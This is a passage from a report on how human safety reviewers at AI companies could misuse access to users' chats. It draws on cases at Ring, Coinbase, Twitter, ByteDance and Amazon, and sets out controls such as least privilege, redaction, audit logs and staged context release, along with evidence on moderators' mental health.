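| Working for a state | Twitter and Saudi Arabia, 2014 to 2015 | Finding out what a dissident has asked |
| Action against critics | ByteDance, 2022 | Searching a reporter's chats for the name of a source |
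| Informing the press | OpenAI's Project Lily, 2026 | Giving transcripts to a journalist |
| Changing a decision | Amazon's marketplace, charged in 2020 | Closing a true flag or banning an innocent user |

### Spying on women through Ring cameras

Ring sells home security cameras that many customers put in bedrooms or use as baby monitors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the company in 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), Ring let every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, watch every customer's videos until September 2017, whether or not their work required it.

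Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Spy Cam". Ring's systems did not detect this, but a colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who at first said it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor did not escalate the report until noticing that the man watched only "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and fired him.

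After this, Ring required customer service agents to get the customer's consent before opening a video, but hundreds of other employees and contractors kept full access. In January 2018 another man used a female colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her recordings. Ring restricted engineers' access the next month, but in May an employee gave information about a customer's recordings to the customer's ex-husband.

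Ring denied breaking the law but agreed to settle. According to the FTC, the settlement required the company to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds and delete videos it had obtained before 2018, along with anything it had derived from them.

The man who spied on his colleague needed only to search for her email address. Safety reviewers who can look up any user could spy on someone's chats in the same way. Reviewers who can open only the cases assigned to them would have to wait for that person to appear in their queue.

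### Bribes for Coinbase customers' data

Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, uses outside firms to answer customers' questions. Criminals paid several support workers outside the United States to copy records they could open as part of their job. Coinbase (2025) told US regulators that the stolen data included addresses, images of passports and driving licences, account balances and transaction histories, but no passwords. The criminals wanted the data so they could pose convincingly as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them money.

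Coinbase's security monitoring had caught these workers opening records without a business need in the months before. The company had fired them and warned customers who might be affected. But it concluded that the incidents were part of one campaign only after the thieves emailed it on 11 May 2025. They demanded $20 million, according to Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*. Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the thieves' arrest and conviction. It estimated the breach would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

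Some of the workers were employees of TaskUs, an outsourcing company. TaskUs told Fortune (2025) that it had identified two people who illegally accessed a client's data, and that it believed they were recruited by a wider criminal campaign that also affected the client's other suppliers. Customers suing over the breach allege a much larger conspiracy inside TaskUs that included team leaders and operations managers. They say one worker had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone and sometimes photographed 200 accounts in a day at $200 a picture (Fortune, 2025). That would be $40,000 a day, which is hard to believe as a regular income. But even if the sums are wrong, the alleged role of the team leaders is worrying because companies rely on supervisors to notice this kind of behaviour.

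A hack of Coinbase affected more than 69,000 customers. In December 2025, the company's chief executive announced that a former customer service agent had been arrested in India over the hack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

OpenAI also uses TaskUs. According to OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, last updated in June 2026, TaskUs and the consultancy Accenture moderate content from its API and from ChatGPT Business, and OpenAI may send them samples of what its models have flagged. OpenAI has not made clear whether contractors also do safety review of consumer chats. TaskUs does this moderation in the Philippines, while its workers in the Coinbase case were in India, and nothing suggests that TaskUs workers have misused OpenAI's data. Still, criminals who have bribed an outsourcing company's support workers could try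 to bribe its moderators too.

### Saudi Arabia's sources inside Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo managed Middle East media partnerships at Twitter from 2013 to 2015. In exchange for $300,000, he gave a Saudi official confidential information about dissidents who posted on the site, according to the Washington Examiner's *High court sides with ex-Twitter employee who gave Saudi Arabia secrets* (2026).

US prosecutors say that a second employee, an engineer called Ali Alzabarah, looked up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. Saudi police had already asked Twitter for information about some of the account holders. Twitter confronted him that December and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial.

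A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to more than three years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction but told the judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025). On 11 June 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously sided with him on one charge, that he had falsified an invoice to obstruct the FBI. He had done this at home in Seattle, but prosecutors charged him in California, where the investigators were based, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The ruling does not clear him of spying for Saudi Arabia, because the court was not asked to decide that.

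A chatbot company could hold even more useful information about dissidents than Twitter did. Twitter's records could help identify who ran an anonymous account, but a dissident's chats might also contain a draft asylum application, friends' names and a plan for the next protest. Questions about protests and police tactics could easily trigger a flag for violence, which would send the chats to a reviewer.

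### ByteDance's search for leakers

In 2022 employees of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, tried to find out who was leaking internal documents to the press. They obtained IP addresses and other data from the TikTok accounts of two journalists to see whether the journalists had been in the same places as ByteDance staff. They also obtained data on a few people connected to the journalists, but didn't find the leakers. In October TikTok publicly denied targeting journalists, but in December ByteDance confirmed the tracking after an internal investigation and fired four employees.

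The aim was to find sources rather than to retaliate openly, although finding them would presumably have led to their dismissal. Unlike in the Ring and Coinbase cases, some of the people involved worked on an internal audit team, whose job was to investigate misconduct, and they seem to have thought they were acting in the company's interest. Background checks and better pay would do little to prevent this kind of misuse.

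AI companies could face the same temptation. A journalist writing about OpenAI may use ChatGPT to transcribe an interview or tidy up notes, so OpenAI's records could contain a source's name. Someone investigating a leak might describe a search for the name as a security matter, and a junior reviewer would find it hard to refuse.

### Paying for a different decision

Outsiders may bribe insiders to influence the decisions they make. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six people with paying more than $100,000 in bribes to Amazon employees and contractors. According to the indictment, the insiders helped reinstate suspended sellers and products, including some that customers had complained were unsafe, and helped get competing sellers suspended. Several defendants later pleaded guilty.

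A corrupt safety reviewer could similarly dismiss an accurate flag or get an innocent user banned. The banned user would probably appeal, which gives the company a chance to notice. A corrupt dismissal would draw no appeal and would look like an honest mistake. If reviewers normally miss 20% of real threats, one who deliberately dismisses a single case will not stand out in the statistics. The company would have to look for other evidence, such as a connection between the reviewer and the user.

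People also tamper with decisions without being paid to. In November 2017 a Twitter support worker, on his last day in the job, deactivated Donald Trump's account, which stayed offline for 11 minutes. The worker later called it a mistake. The account was easy to restore, but a malicious referral to the police could put someone in danger before anyone at the AI company noticed.

### Project Lily

The largest known disclosure about people reading AI conversations concerns quality rating. In September 2026, Cox revealed that contractors rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, which calls the work Project Lily internally. They check, for example, whether an answer is condescending or whether the chatbot pretends to be human. The project is separate from the teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats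 Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it first removes personal information with a model called Privacy Filter. But OpenAI acknowledges that sensitive details sometimes get through, and its page on the filter says the model can miss uncommon identifiers. Contractors can also see, above the prompt, a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. A neighbour could recognise someone from a rare illness, a job and the name of a small town.

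Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what its contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may access certain personal information as part of their job.

Project Lily became public because Cox's outlet, 404 Media, obtained internal instructions, Slack messages and users' prompts. Fortune blamed low pay for the bribery of Coinbase's support workers, but low pay probably doesn't explain this leak, because the reviewers reportedly earned more than $50 an hour. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

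Leaks to the press are harder to judge than the other kinds of misuse. This leak told users something many did not know, and the public also learned of the staff debate over Tumbler Ridge through the press. Punishing every unauthorised disclosure would also deter employees like the one who exposed the spying at Ring. But the users whose prompts reached a reporter had not agreed to share them. The instructions alone would have revealed most of what mattered about the project, although a few real prompts made the story much harder to deny.

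### What users must be told

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before the article was published, but afterwards it pointed to a help page. Its policy says a limited number of authorised staff and "trusted service providers" may access users' content for purposes that include improving its models, subject to access controls and confidentiality requirements. Users can opt out of having their chats used to improve the models.

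Two users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in September 2026. They allege that the company misled them about privacy and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Constantin argues that European law required OpenAI to tell users, when it collected their conversations, who would receive them. The argument relies on *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 decision of the EU's Court of Justice. An EU banking authority had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. It had not told these people that Deloitte would receive their comments. The court held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation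 collects their data, even if the recipient can't work out who they are. On this reasoning, OpenAI must still tell users who will receive their chats if it hides usernames from contractors.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The case was decided under the data protection law for EU institutions, which is separate from the one for companies, though closely similar. It also concerned who receives data, while the complaint about Project Lily is mainly that users don't realise people are reading their chats. OpenAI could argue that "trusted service providers" covers the contractors. A regulator might reply that most users would take those words to mean a company that runs servers. Clearer wording is possible, since Google tells Gemini users that humans review some of their saved chats.

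The answer matters less for safety review, because users usually can't opt out even if they know about it. But users who know that a person may read a flagged conversation can at least decide what to type.

### Why AI conversations are so sensitive

OpenAI has called its users' chats "among the most sensitive information in your digital life". It was fighting a demand from The New York Times for 20 million conversations as evidence in a lawsuit at the time, so it had a reason to stress their privacy, but the description seems right. According to *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025), chief executive Sam Altman warned in July 2025 that a court could force OpenAI to hand over users' most sensitive conversations, and called this "very screwed up".

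People ask chatbots about things they would not tell a friend, partly because they think nobody is listening. A user may confess to an affair or a theft, describe symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection, or paste in a contract that their employer has not announced. Someone with access to the chat could use the confession or the symptoms for blackmail, and the contract could be worth a lot to a competitor or an investor. A chat may also explain, in the user's own words, why they are looking for a divorce lawyer, while a search history might show only that they looked.

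Chats also contain information about people who never used the chatbot, such as a user's depressed daughter or violent husband. These people can't opt out or delete anything, and they will probably never know that the conversation exists.

Some of what users write is untrue, which can make a leak worse. A confession invented for a role-play could ruin someone's reputation as badly as a real one, particularly if the leaker omits the message that set up the story.

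A safety queue gathers the most dangerous material in one place. In the first worked example, the queue held 16 real threats and 184 false positives. The false positives would be sensitive too, because things like violent fantasies and furious complaints about a spouse are most likely to mislead classifiers. The queue may also label each conversation by category, such as self-harm or sexual content, which would let a blackmailer find material without searching.

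### Whether engineers are the greater risk

A reviewer typically sees one case at a time, while an engineer who maintains the database may be able to read millions of conversations. If so, a company that focuses on controlling reviewers could be addressing the smaller risk.

If someone steals an AI company's entire archive of chats, the thief is much more likely to be an engineer, or a hacker using an engineer's account, than a reviewer. The cases at Ring and Twitter support this. Ring restricted its customer service agents' access first, while an engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could still watch footage from inside customers' bedrooms. At Twitter, an engineer allegedly looked up thousands of accounts.

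People who open one record at a time can still take a lot of data. Coinbase's support workers did so, and the breach affected more than 69,000 customers. At the pace assumed in the ChatGPT example, a safety reviewer reads 120 cases a week, or about 5,500 in a 46-week working year. Flagged cases are, on average, far more sensitive than randomly chosen chats. Reviewers may also need the account's history, which reveals more about the user.

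There may also be many more reviewers than engineers with full access. Suppose each person independently has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing their access (an invented figure). With 20 engineers, the chance of at least one case in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With the 750 reviewers from the ChatGPT example, it is 1 − 0.999⁷⁵⁰, or about 53%. Cases aren't fully independent in practice, because bribery schemes tend to involve several colleagues at once, but a larger team still gives criminals more people to approach.

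Engineers probably pose the greater risk of a single very large theft, while reviewers pose the greater risk of frequent small ones. A small theft can still harm its victim about as much as a large one, as when a reviewer reads his ex-wife's chats.

### Why a lack of reports proves little

None of the cases above involves a safety reviewer at an AI company. The absence of such cases is only weak evidence that these reviewers behave well, because misuse can easily go unnoticed. Ring learned of the incidents in the FTC's complaint only because employees or former employees reported them. Ring had no basic system for detecting improper access before February 2019, so according to the FTC it has "no idea" how often such access occurred. The FTC considered it highly likely that many other incidents went undetected.

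Users are unlikely to notice when someone reads their chats, because it leaves no sign they can see. Coinbase's customers, by contrast, might have become suspicious when a stranger phoned and knew their balance. Even when a company catches an employee, it may prefer to fire the person without telling the public. Silence was much harder for Coinbase because it was a listed company facing extortion and a bill of hundreds of millions of dollars.

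If each incident had a 5% chance of ever becoming public, a company with 20 incidents would still have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of them did. Reports can also take years to appear. The FTC published its account of the spying at Ring almost six years after it happened.

A company could offer better evidence by publishing how many improper look-ups it found and how it searched for them. A company that found three cases by checking every access record would be more reassuring than one that found none because it only waited for a colleague to complain.

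## Limiting what reviewers can see and do

Ring's employees could spy on customers because the company had given every employee access to every video. The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access the current case requires. It appears in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST. The table lists the main controls in roughly the order a safety reviewer would encounter them.

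| Control | What it mainly stops | How it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and contract terms | Hiring people with a record of fraud or stalking | Criminals approach people after they are hired | Improper look-ups cluster at one site or supplier |
| Assigned cases instead of free search | Looking up an ex-partner, critic or dissident | Reviewers swap or return cases until the right one arrives | Unusually many swapped or returned cases |
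| Hidden names and redaction | Identifying strangers and selling their secrets | Software misses details, or the story gives the person away | Personal details in a random sample of redacted cases |
| Temporary access with approval | Browsing an account out of curiosity | Managers approve everything | Approvals within seconds and almost no refusals |
| Locked-down workstations | Copying data in bulk | Someone photographs the screen | A planted fake record turns up outside the company |
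| Logs that someone reads | Repeated snooping | Nobody reads them | Planted improper look-ups go unnoticed |
| A second person for grave actions | Paid-for bans and malicious police reports | The second person agrees automatically | Almost no disagreements |
| Removing access on leaving | Theft or sabotage by former staff | A supplier doesn't report that someone has left | Active accounts for people who are no longer on the payroll |

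### Vetting and case assignment

Vetting probably stops less misuse than the other controls, because a background check covers only what someone has already done. Coinbase's support workers could have passed any check before criminals offered them money. Checks also slow hiring, and if they take a month, new surge staff can't help with a backlog that arrives this week.

Contracts can add further safeguards, such as banning phones at the desk or requiring a supplier to report suspected misuse within a day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA encourages organisations in its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020) to build a culture in which staff report worrying behaviour. That works only if supervisors take the reports seriously, and one supervisor at Ring at first did not.

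Assigning cases to reviewers instead of letting them search freely makes it much harder for them to target a particular person. If software assigns cases at random among 750 reviewers, and four conversations by a reviewer's ex-wife are flagged in a year, he has about a 0.5% chance of receiving at least one of them. In a language team of ten, his chance is about 34%. Small teams therefore need another rule, such as never assigning a case to a reviewer who shares the user's address or surname.

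Reviewers who can't search freely can't check for themselves whether a banned user has opened a second account, as Van Rootselaar did. Software can look for linked accounts and attach them to the case, or a small separate team can search for them.

### How much automated redaction misses

Safety reviewers rarely need to know the user's name. The system can show them the account's history under a code, and only the people who prepare a police referral need the real identity. Removing personal details from the conversation itself is much harder.

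*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) compared Presidio with several large language models on 1,000 online tutoring sessions containing about 116,000 messages. Presidio is a free Microsoft tool that combines fixed patterns with software for recognising names. The tutoring platform had already removed the original personal details, so the researchers reconstructed them with an AI model, which makes the results approximate.

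Three other studies tested tools on different kinds of text. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) used clinical notes, and *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) used a sample workflow for turning CVs into profiles. *REDACT* (2026) separately measured how often tools detected the most sensitive details. OpenAI (2026) published results for Privacy Filter, the model it uses to clean the chats that quality raters read.

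| Text | Tool | Personal details missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring chats | Presidio | 22% to 25% |
| Tutoring chats | Gemini 3 Pro / Claude 4.5 Opus / GPT-5.2 | 24% / 27% / 29% |
| Invented legal and medical questions | Privacy Filter, before tuning | About 20% |
| Large synthetic benchmark | Privacy Filter | 2% |
| Clinical notes | Best trained models / Presidio | 1% / 9% |
| Sample CV workflow | Presidio / fixed patterns alone | 0% / 11% |
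| Most sensitive details in *REDACT* | Presidio / GPT-4.1 / Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% / 26% / 23% |

The tools missed far more personal details in the tutoring chats than in the clinical notes or CVs, probably because people type carelessly in chats. For example, Presidio caught the name in "hey Olivia" but missed it in "hey olivia". However, the studies count details differently, and newer models may do better.

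If the tool misses 25% of identifying details, and each miss is independent, it will fully clean a conversation containing five such details only 24% of the time. Even with a 2% miss rate, about one such conversation in ten would still contain an identifying detail.

Privacy Filter also depends heavily on nearby words. In OpenAI's English tests, it missed 8% of phone numbers when the text first explained what the number was, and 68% when the number stood alone. When an explanation came first, it missed about 4% of all personal details in English but 18% to 29% in eleven other languages. A company should therefore test redaction separately in each language.

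Redaction tools also remove too much. About three in four of Presidio's redactions in the tutoring chats were wrong, mostly because it labelled numbers in maths problems as dates. Detectors that do well on benchmarks can still flag too much in ordinary chats, so *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) uses 100,000 real chatbot conversations to set the thresholds for its comparison.

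Redacting too much is particularly harmful in safety review. "I'll be outside Anna's flat on Friday" contains a name, a place and a date, and a reviewer who sees black bars in place of all three can't tell whether it is a threat. Labels such as "ex-girlfriend", "her home" and "in two days" would preserve most of the meaning. OpenAI warns that too much redaction can remove context a reviewer needs.

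Many people would still be recognisable even if every name were removed. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) found real chatbot messages in which users disclosed things about themselves even though a detector found no names, email addresses, companies or places. People also disagree about what to hide. In *RedactionBench* (2026), 85 participants agreed with the benchmark's labels on 89.4% of the details labelled as mandatory to remove, but on only 47.7% of those that depend on context.

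The fastest tool that caught everything in the CV workflow took about 13 milliseconds per text, so speed is not a serious obstacle to redaction. Redaction is worth using as a first layer, but a company shouldn't treat redacted conversations as anonymous.

### Approvals, workstations and logs

According to Microsoft's documentation on abuse monitoring, its reviewers have no standing access to the conversations Azure customers have with AI models. Reviewers must request access when they need it, and a team manager must approve the request, an arrangement called just-in-time access. The documentation does not specify how long the access lasts.

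If a manager spent one minute approving access for each of the 90,000 weekly flags in the ChatGPT example, the approvals would take 1,500 hours a week, or the full reading time of 50 people. Managers would probably stop reading the requests. It makes more sense to grant access to the assigned conversation automatically and require approval only for the rest of the account. If 5% of cases needed approval and each took three minutes, seven or eight people could handle them. The company could test these managers by occasionally sending them an unjustified request.

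Microsoft's reviewers also have to use secure workstations, which are computers locked down for sensitive work. These can block copying, printing and USB drives, but they can't stop someone from photographing the screen, as a worker allegedly did in the Coinbase case. Requiring reviewers to work in a supervised room without phones would help, though it rules out working from home and makes night shifts harder to staff.

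Locked-down computers can also make reviewers less accurate. Someone who can't look up a phrase online may not realise that a threatening message is a song lyric or local slang. A separate browser that doesn't accept text pasted from a case would let reviewers look things up with less risk of a leak.

The Federal Trade Commission's settlement with Ring required safeguards on human review of customers' videos. It also required multi-factor authentication for employees' accounts, so that no one could log in with only a stolen password.

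Anthropic logs every access to the business conversations it retains for its most capable models. It describes the log as tamper-proof, and reviewers can't suppress or change the entries. The log preserves evidence, but someone still has to look for misuse and connect separate incidents, which Coinbase did too late.

Automated rules can find improper look-ups more efficiently than random checks of log entries. They can pick out a reviewer who opens a case that belongs to someone else, returns to a closed case, or often requests full accounts but then dismisses the flag without mentioning anything in them. If auditors instead check a random 1% of entries, a reviewer who makes ten improper look-ups has only about a 10% chance of having any of them checked. The people who read the logs shouldn't report to the manager whose team they are checking. NIST similarly advises separating the staff who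 control access from those who run the audits.

Business customers of Anthropic can also ask for logs that show when someone has accessed their data. Consumers would benefit from something similar. Telling users immediately could warn someone planning an attack, but a company could wait several months and leave out cases that are still open.

### A second person, and staff who leave

Requiring two people to approve an action makes it harder for a corrupt reviewer to ban an innocent user or send the police to someone's home. NIST recommends rotating the pairs to reduce the risk of collusion. It also tells organisations to consider the danger of delay when safety requires an immediate response.

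Requiring two people to agree on a police referral may add only a short delay, because an investigator already recommends the referral and a manager approves it. A company could also require two people to agree on a permanent ban, and suspend the account temporarily while it waits for the second opinion.

A second person can't check every dismissal because there are too many, but the samples that experts re-review to measure accuracy can also expose corrupt dismissals. To test whether second reviewers actually check the decisions they are given, the company can plant a few obviously wrong ones and count how many they reverse.

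Companies need to address the risk from departing reviewers before their last day. The Twitter worker who deactivated Donald Trump's account still had that power on his final shift. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division has found that people who steal their employer's data often do so in the weeks around their resignation. After a reviewer resigns, the company could let them keep reading assigned cases but remove their power to ban users, and someone should check their recent log entries.

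A company can automatically compare active accounts with its payroll every day at almost no cost. For contractors, it also needs the supplier's staff list, which should show who has moved to another client while still working for the supplier.

### What AI companies disclose about these controls

OpenAI's public description of reviewers' access is short. In its April 2026 post, the company calls this access "limited, conducted within secure systems" and subject to confidentiality and data protection requirements. Its November 2024 contract terms for business customers are more specific, but they cover the company's security in general and do not mention safety reviewers.

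| Company | Disclosed controls | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Background checks for employees where legal, approval for access to stored customer data, an audit trail, periodic access audits, limits on removable media, prompt removal of access on leaving | Annual audits of its security practices, but not clearly of reviewers' tools |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Employees only, secure workstations, just-in-time approval | Not stated for these controls |
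| Anthropic, consumer products | Only designated Trust & Safety staff, when they need to know; least privilege; annual training | Independent assessors evaluate its security, but not clearly reviewers' tools |
| Anthropic, most capable models for businesses | Approved reviewers only, tamper-proof log | As above |
| Google | For at least one AI product, disconnects conversations from accounts before reviewers see them | Not stated for this control |

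OpenAI's audits include SOC 2 Type II, in which an independent auditor tests whether a company's chosen security controls worked over a period, usually several months. Customers can ask for summary details. Anthropic makes its assessors' attestations available on its Trust Center web page. These audits are a good sign, but a company can pass one without the auditor testing whether a safety reviewer could look up someone they know, such as an ex-wife.

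Anthropic's rules also differ between customers. On its page for consumers, Anthropic promises that only designated staff may read conversations to enforce its usage policy, but it does not mention a tamper-proof log. Google's promise, made in its *Chat AI Privacy Hub*, concerns quality rating rather than safety review.

Encryption can protect data from engineers as well as reviewers. In one arrangement, OpenAI stores business customers' content but the customers hold the encryption keys. OpenAI keeps no copy of the keys, so its staff can't read the content even if they have access to the database. This would be hard to offer consumers, because OpenAI couldn't investigate a threat unless the user who made it handed over the key.

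### Releasing context in stages

A reviewer who sees more of an account can judge the user's intent better, but also sees more that is unrelated to the threat. Suppose a user writes that a manager has ruined his life, that she locks up the shop alone on Fridays, and that "she'll get what's coming to her". A company could release the material to the reviewer in three stages.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What it may settle | What it exposes |
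|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted excerpt | The flagged message and a few around it, with "manager" in place of her name | Obvious jokes, lyrics and fiction | Little, if redaction works |
| Full conversation | Everything that he and the chatbot wrote | Whether he is drafting a complaint or planning an attack | His antidepressants and debts |
| Full account | Earlier conversations and linked accounts | Whether he has asked about weapons or her route home | His divorce, his daughter's illness, years of unrelated chats |

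The excerpt looks alarming. The full conversation might show that he is writing to head office about stolen wages and that "what's coming" is a disciplinary hearing. His account history might instead show that he asked last week how to buy a gun without a licence. More context can clear a user or make the case much more serious, and the reviewer can't know in advance which.

Releasing context in stages could also save time. Suppose reviewers in the ChatGPT example spend 3 minutes on each of 90,000 excerpts, another 15 minutes on the full conversation in 30% of cases, and another 45 minutes on the account in 3%. This would take about 13,300 hours a week, or the work of about 440 reviewers instead of 750. They would open 2,700 full accounts instead of up to 90,000.

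The disadvantage is that each stage gives reviewers another chance to dismiss a real threat. If reviewers at each of the three stages forward 90% of the real threats they see, only 59 of the 81 get through all three, compared with 65 in the original example. The company could reduce these losses by letting reviewers dismiss only clearly harmless excerpts and having them send anything uncertain to the next stage.

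When software flags a pattern across several messages, the reviewer should start with all of those messages, even if they come from different conversations, rather than with an excerpt. The user who spent several evenings asking about a courthouse never wrote an alarming message, so any short excerpt would look harmless.

When someone may be in immediate danger, reviewers also need a way to open everything without waiting for approval. A second person should check each use of this override the next day. If reviewers use it in a fifth of all cases, either the access stages are too restrictive or reviewers are using it to save time.

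A company can measure how much context helps reviewers by giving the same test cases to three groups, one that sees only the flagged excerpt, one that sees the whole conversation and one that sees the full account. If reviewers with the full account catch no more threats than those with the conversation, they probably don't need account access for that kind of case. The test needs several kinds of case, because account history could help a lot with stalking and very little with a bomb threat. No AI company discussed here appears to have published such a test.

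When a flag concerns violence, reviewers should probably start with a lightly redacted conversation rather than a short excerpt. A few messages are often not enough to judge a threat, and most of the loss of privacy comes from opening the rest of the account.

### Employees and contractors

Companies can use their own employees for safety review, as Microsoft does for Azure, or hire an outsourcing company. Google does both for its human review of Gemini chats.

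Employees are easier to control than contractors because the company chooses them, sees their disciplinary records and can remove their access itself. With contractors, it depends on the supplier's managers, who may hesitate to report misuse for fear of losing the contract. The company can reduce this dependence by running the reviewers' accounts and logs itself. OpenAI's terms include a formal security assessment of every outside supplier, but this won't show what an individual reviewer does during a shift.

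Contractors are usually cheaper than employees, especially in countries with low wages, and a company can add or drop them quickly. But low pay makes bribes more tempting. At the $200 a picture alleged in the Coinbase case, someone who earns $500 a month (an invented figure) could make more than a month's pay by selling three pictures, while an employee who earns $8,000 a month would need to sell 40 to match a month's pay.

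The telecoms company AT&T had this problem before Coinbase did. In 2015 it agreed to pay $25 million to settle an investigation by the US Federal Communications Commission, after workers at call centres in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines accessed customers' records without authorisation. The breaches affected almost 280,000 people. Employing reviewers directly doesn't remove the risk, since Abouammo and the best-known person to spy on Ring's customers were both employees.

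The best argument for using contractors is that they can cover more languages. An outsourcing company can share one Maltese speaker among several clients that each have too few Maltese cases to employ someone full time, but that person then sees private data from all of them. Rules about where reviewers are located make recruitment even harder. Microsoft uses reviewers in the European Economic Area for Azure resources there, so it has to find speakers of every language it needs within the region.

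Some business customers will have their own staff review flags instead, an option consumers don't have. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many of these businesses have rules about who may see information such as privileged legal material and drug-safety reports, and already have staff trained and cleared to handle it.

A sensible division gives contractors clear violations and redacted conversations, and reserves full accounts, permanent bans and police referrals for employees. This limits what a bribed contractor can sell or do. When only a contractor speaks the user's language, an employee could choose which parts of the account the contractor reads. That would take longer, but it would be safer than giving the contractor the whole account or asking the employee to judge a threat from a machine translation.

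## Protecting reviewers from psychological harm

There seems to be no published study of the mental health of people who review flagged AI conversations. The closest evidence comes from content moderators, who check posts, images and videos for social media and other online companies. Many moderators report serious distress, and several groups of them have sued.

### How common distress is among moderators

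*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the newest survey, covers 134 current and former moderators in Africa, most of whom worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. It measured distress with the CORE-10, a ten-question scale that runs from 0 to 40. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) used the same scale at a company that moderates content in the entertainment industry. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed moderators in several countries and included clinical interviews with a small US group. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed new moderators at TaskUs, the outsourcing company that also moderates content for OpenAI.

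| Study | Sample | Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 current and former moderators in Africa | CORE-10 | Spence and DeMarco's sample | Average of 21.9, against 10.7 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166 moderators, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines | Questionnaires | None | 49% above the cut-off for depression, 26% for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) |
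| Gauthier and colleagues, US | 19 moderators near Seattle | Questionnaires and clinical interviews | 26 tech-support workers and data labellers | PTSD by questionnaire: 26% against 15%. PTSD by interview: 5% against 0% |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 moderators at one company | CORE-10 | The same researchers' earlier surveys | 24% with moderate or worse distress, against 35% earlier |
| Savio and colleagues | 311 new moderators at TaskUs | Trauma symptoms from other people's suffering, on a scale of 10 to 50 | The same group later | 21.1 at the start, 21.2 about a year later |

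The best of this evidence comes from the clinical interviews, which suggest that questionnaires overstate how many moderators have PTSD. Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, but trained interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one. With so few people, the true rate could be as high as 26%. The interviewers also found that 58% of the moderators had had major depression in the past, compared with 27% of the other workers. Nobody had assessed either group before they took their jobs, so the depression may have started before the moderation work.

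Moderators in Africa seem to be much worse off than those elsewhere, but part of the difference probably comes from who answered. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through moderators' online groups, and people who were unwell or angry at their employers may have been keener to take part. Former moderators made up 62% of their sample, while Spence and DeMarco surveyed only current staff. The 44 current TikTok moderators in Africa are a fairer comparison. They averaged 17.2, still well above 10.7, and about 64% of them had moderate or worse distress.

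The 49 former Meta moderators in the African survey had the worst results. Some of them may be suing the company, which could affect their answers. Surveys of current staff may instead understate the harm, because the people worst affected may already have left. Former TikTok moderators in Africa scored about four points higher on average than current ones, a moderate difference (0.49 standard deviations). Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret this as lasting harm, but it could also mean that the most distressed people leave first.

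Gonzalez and Matias concluded in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) that researchers still struggle to measure reviewers' mental health well enough to judge whether a change at work has helped. At Spence and DeMarco's company, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Moderation probably harms a substantial minority of the people who do it, and many more where working conditions are poor.

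### Sama's workers in Kenya

In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company, and took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. All four workers Time interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them, and one had recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual passage. They also said counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that staff could see licensed therapists at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content.

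This case is the most relevant to safety review because the workers read text, including some passages of more than 1,000 words. But four interviews are too few to show how common the harm was.

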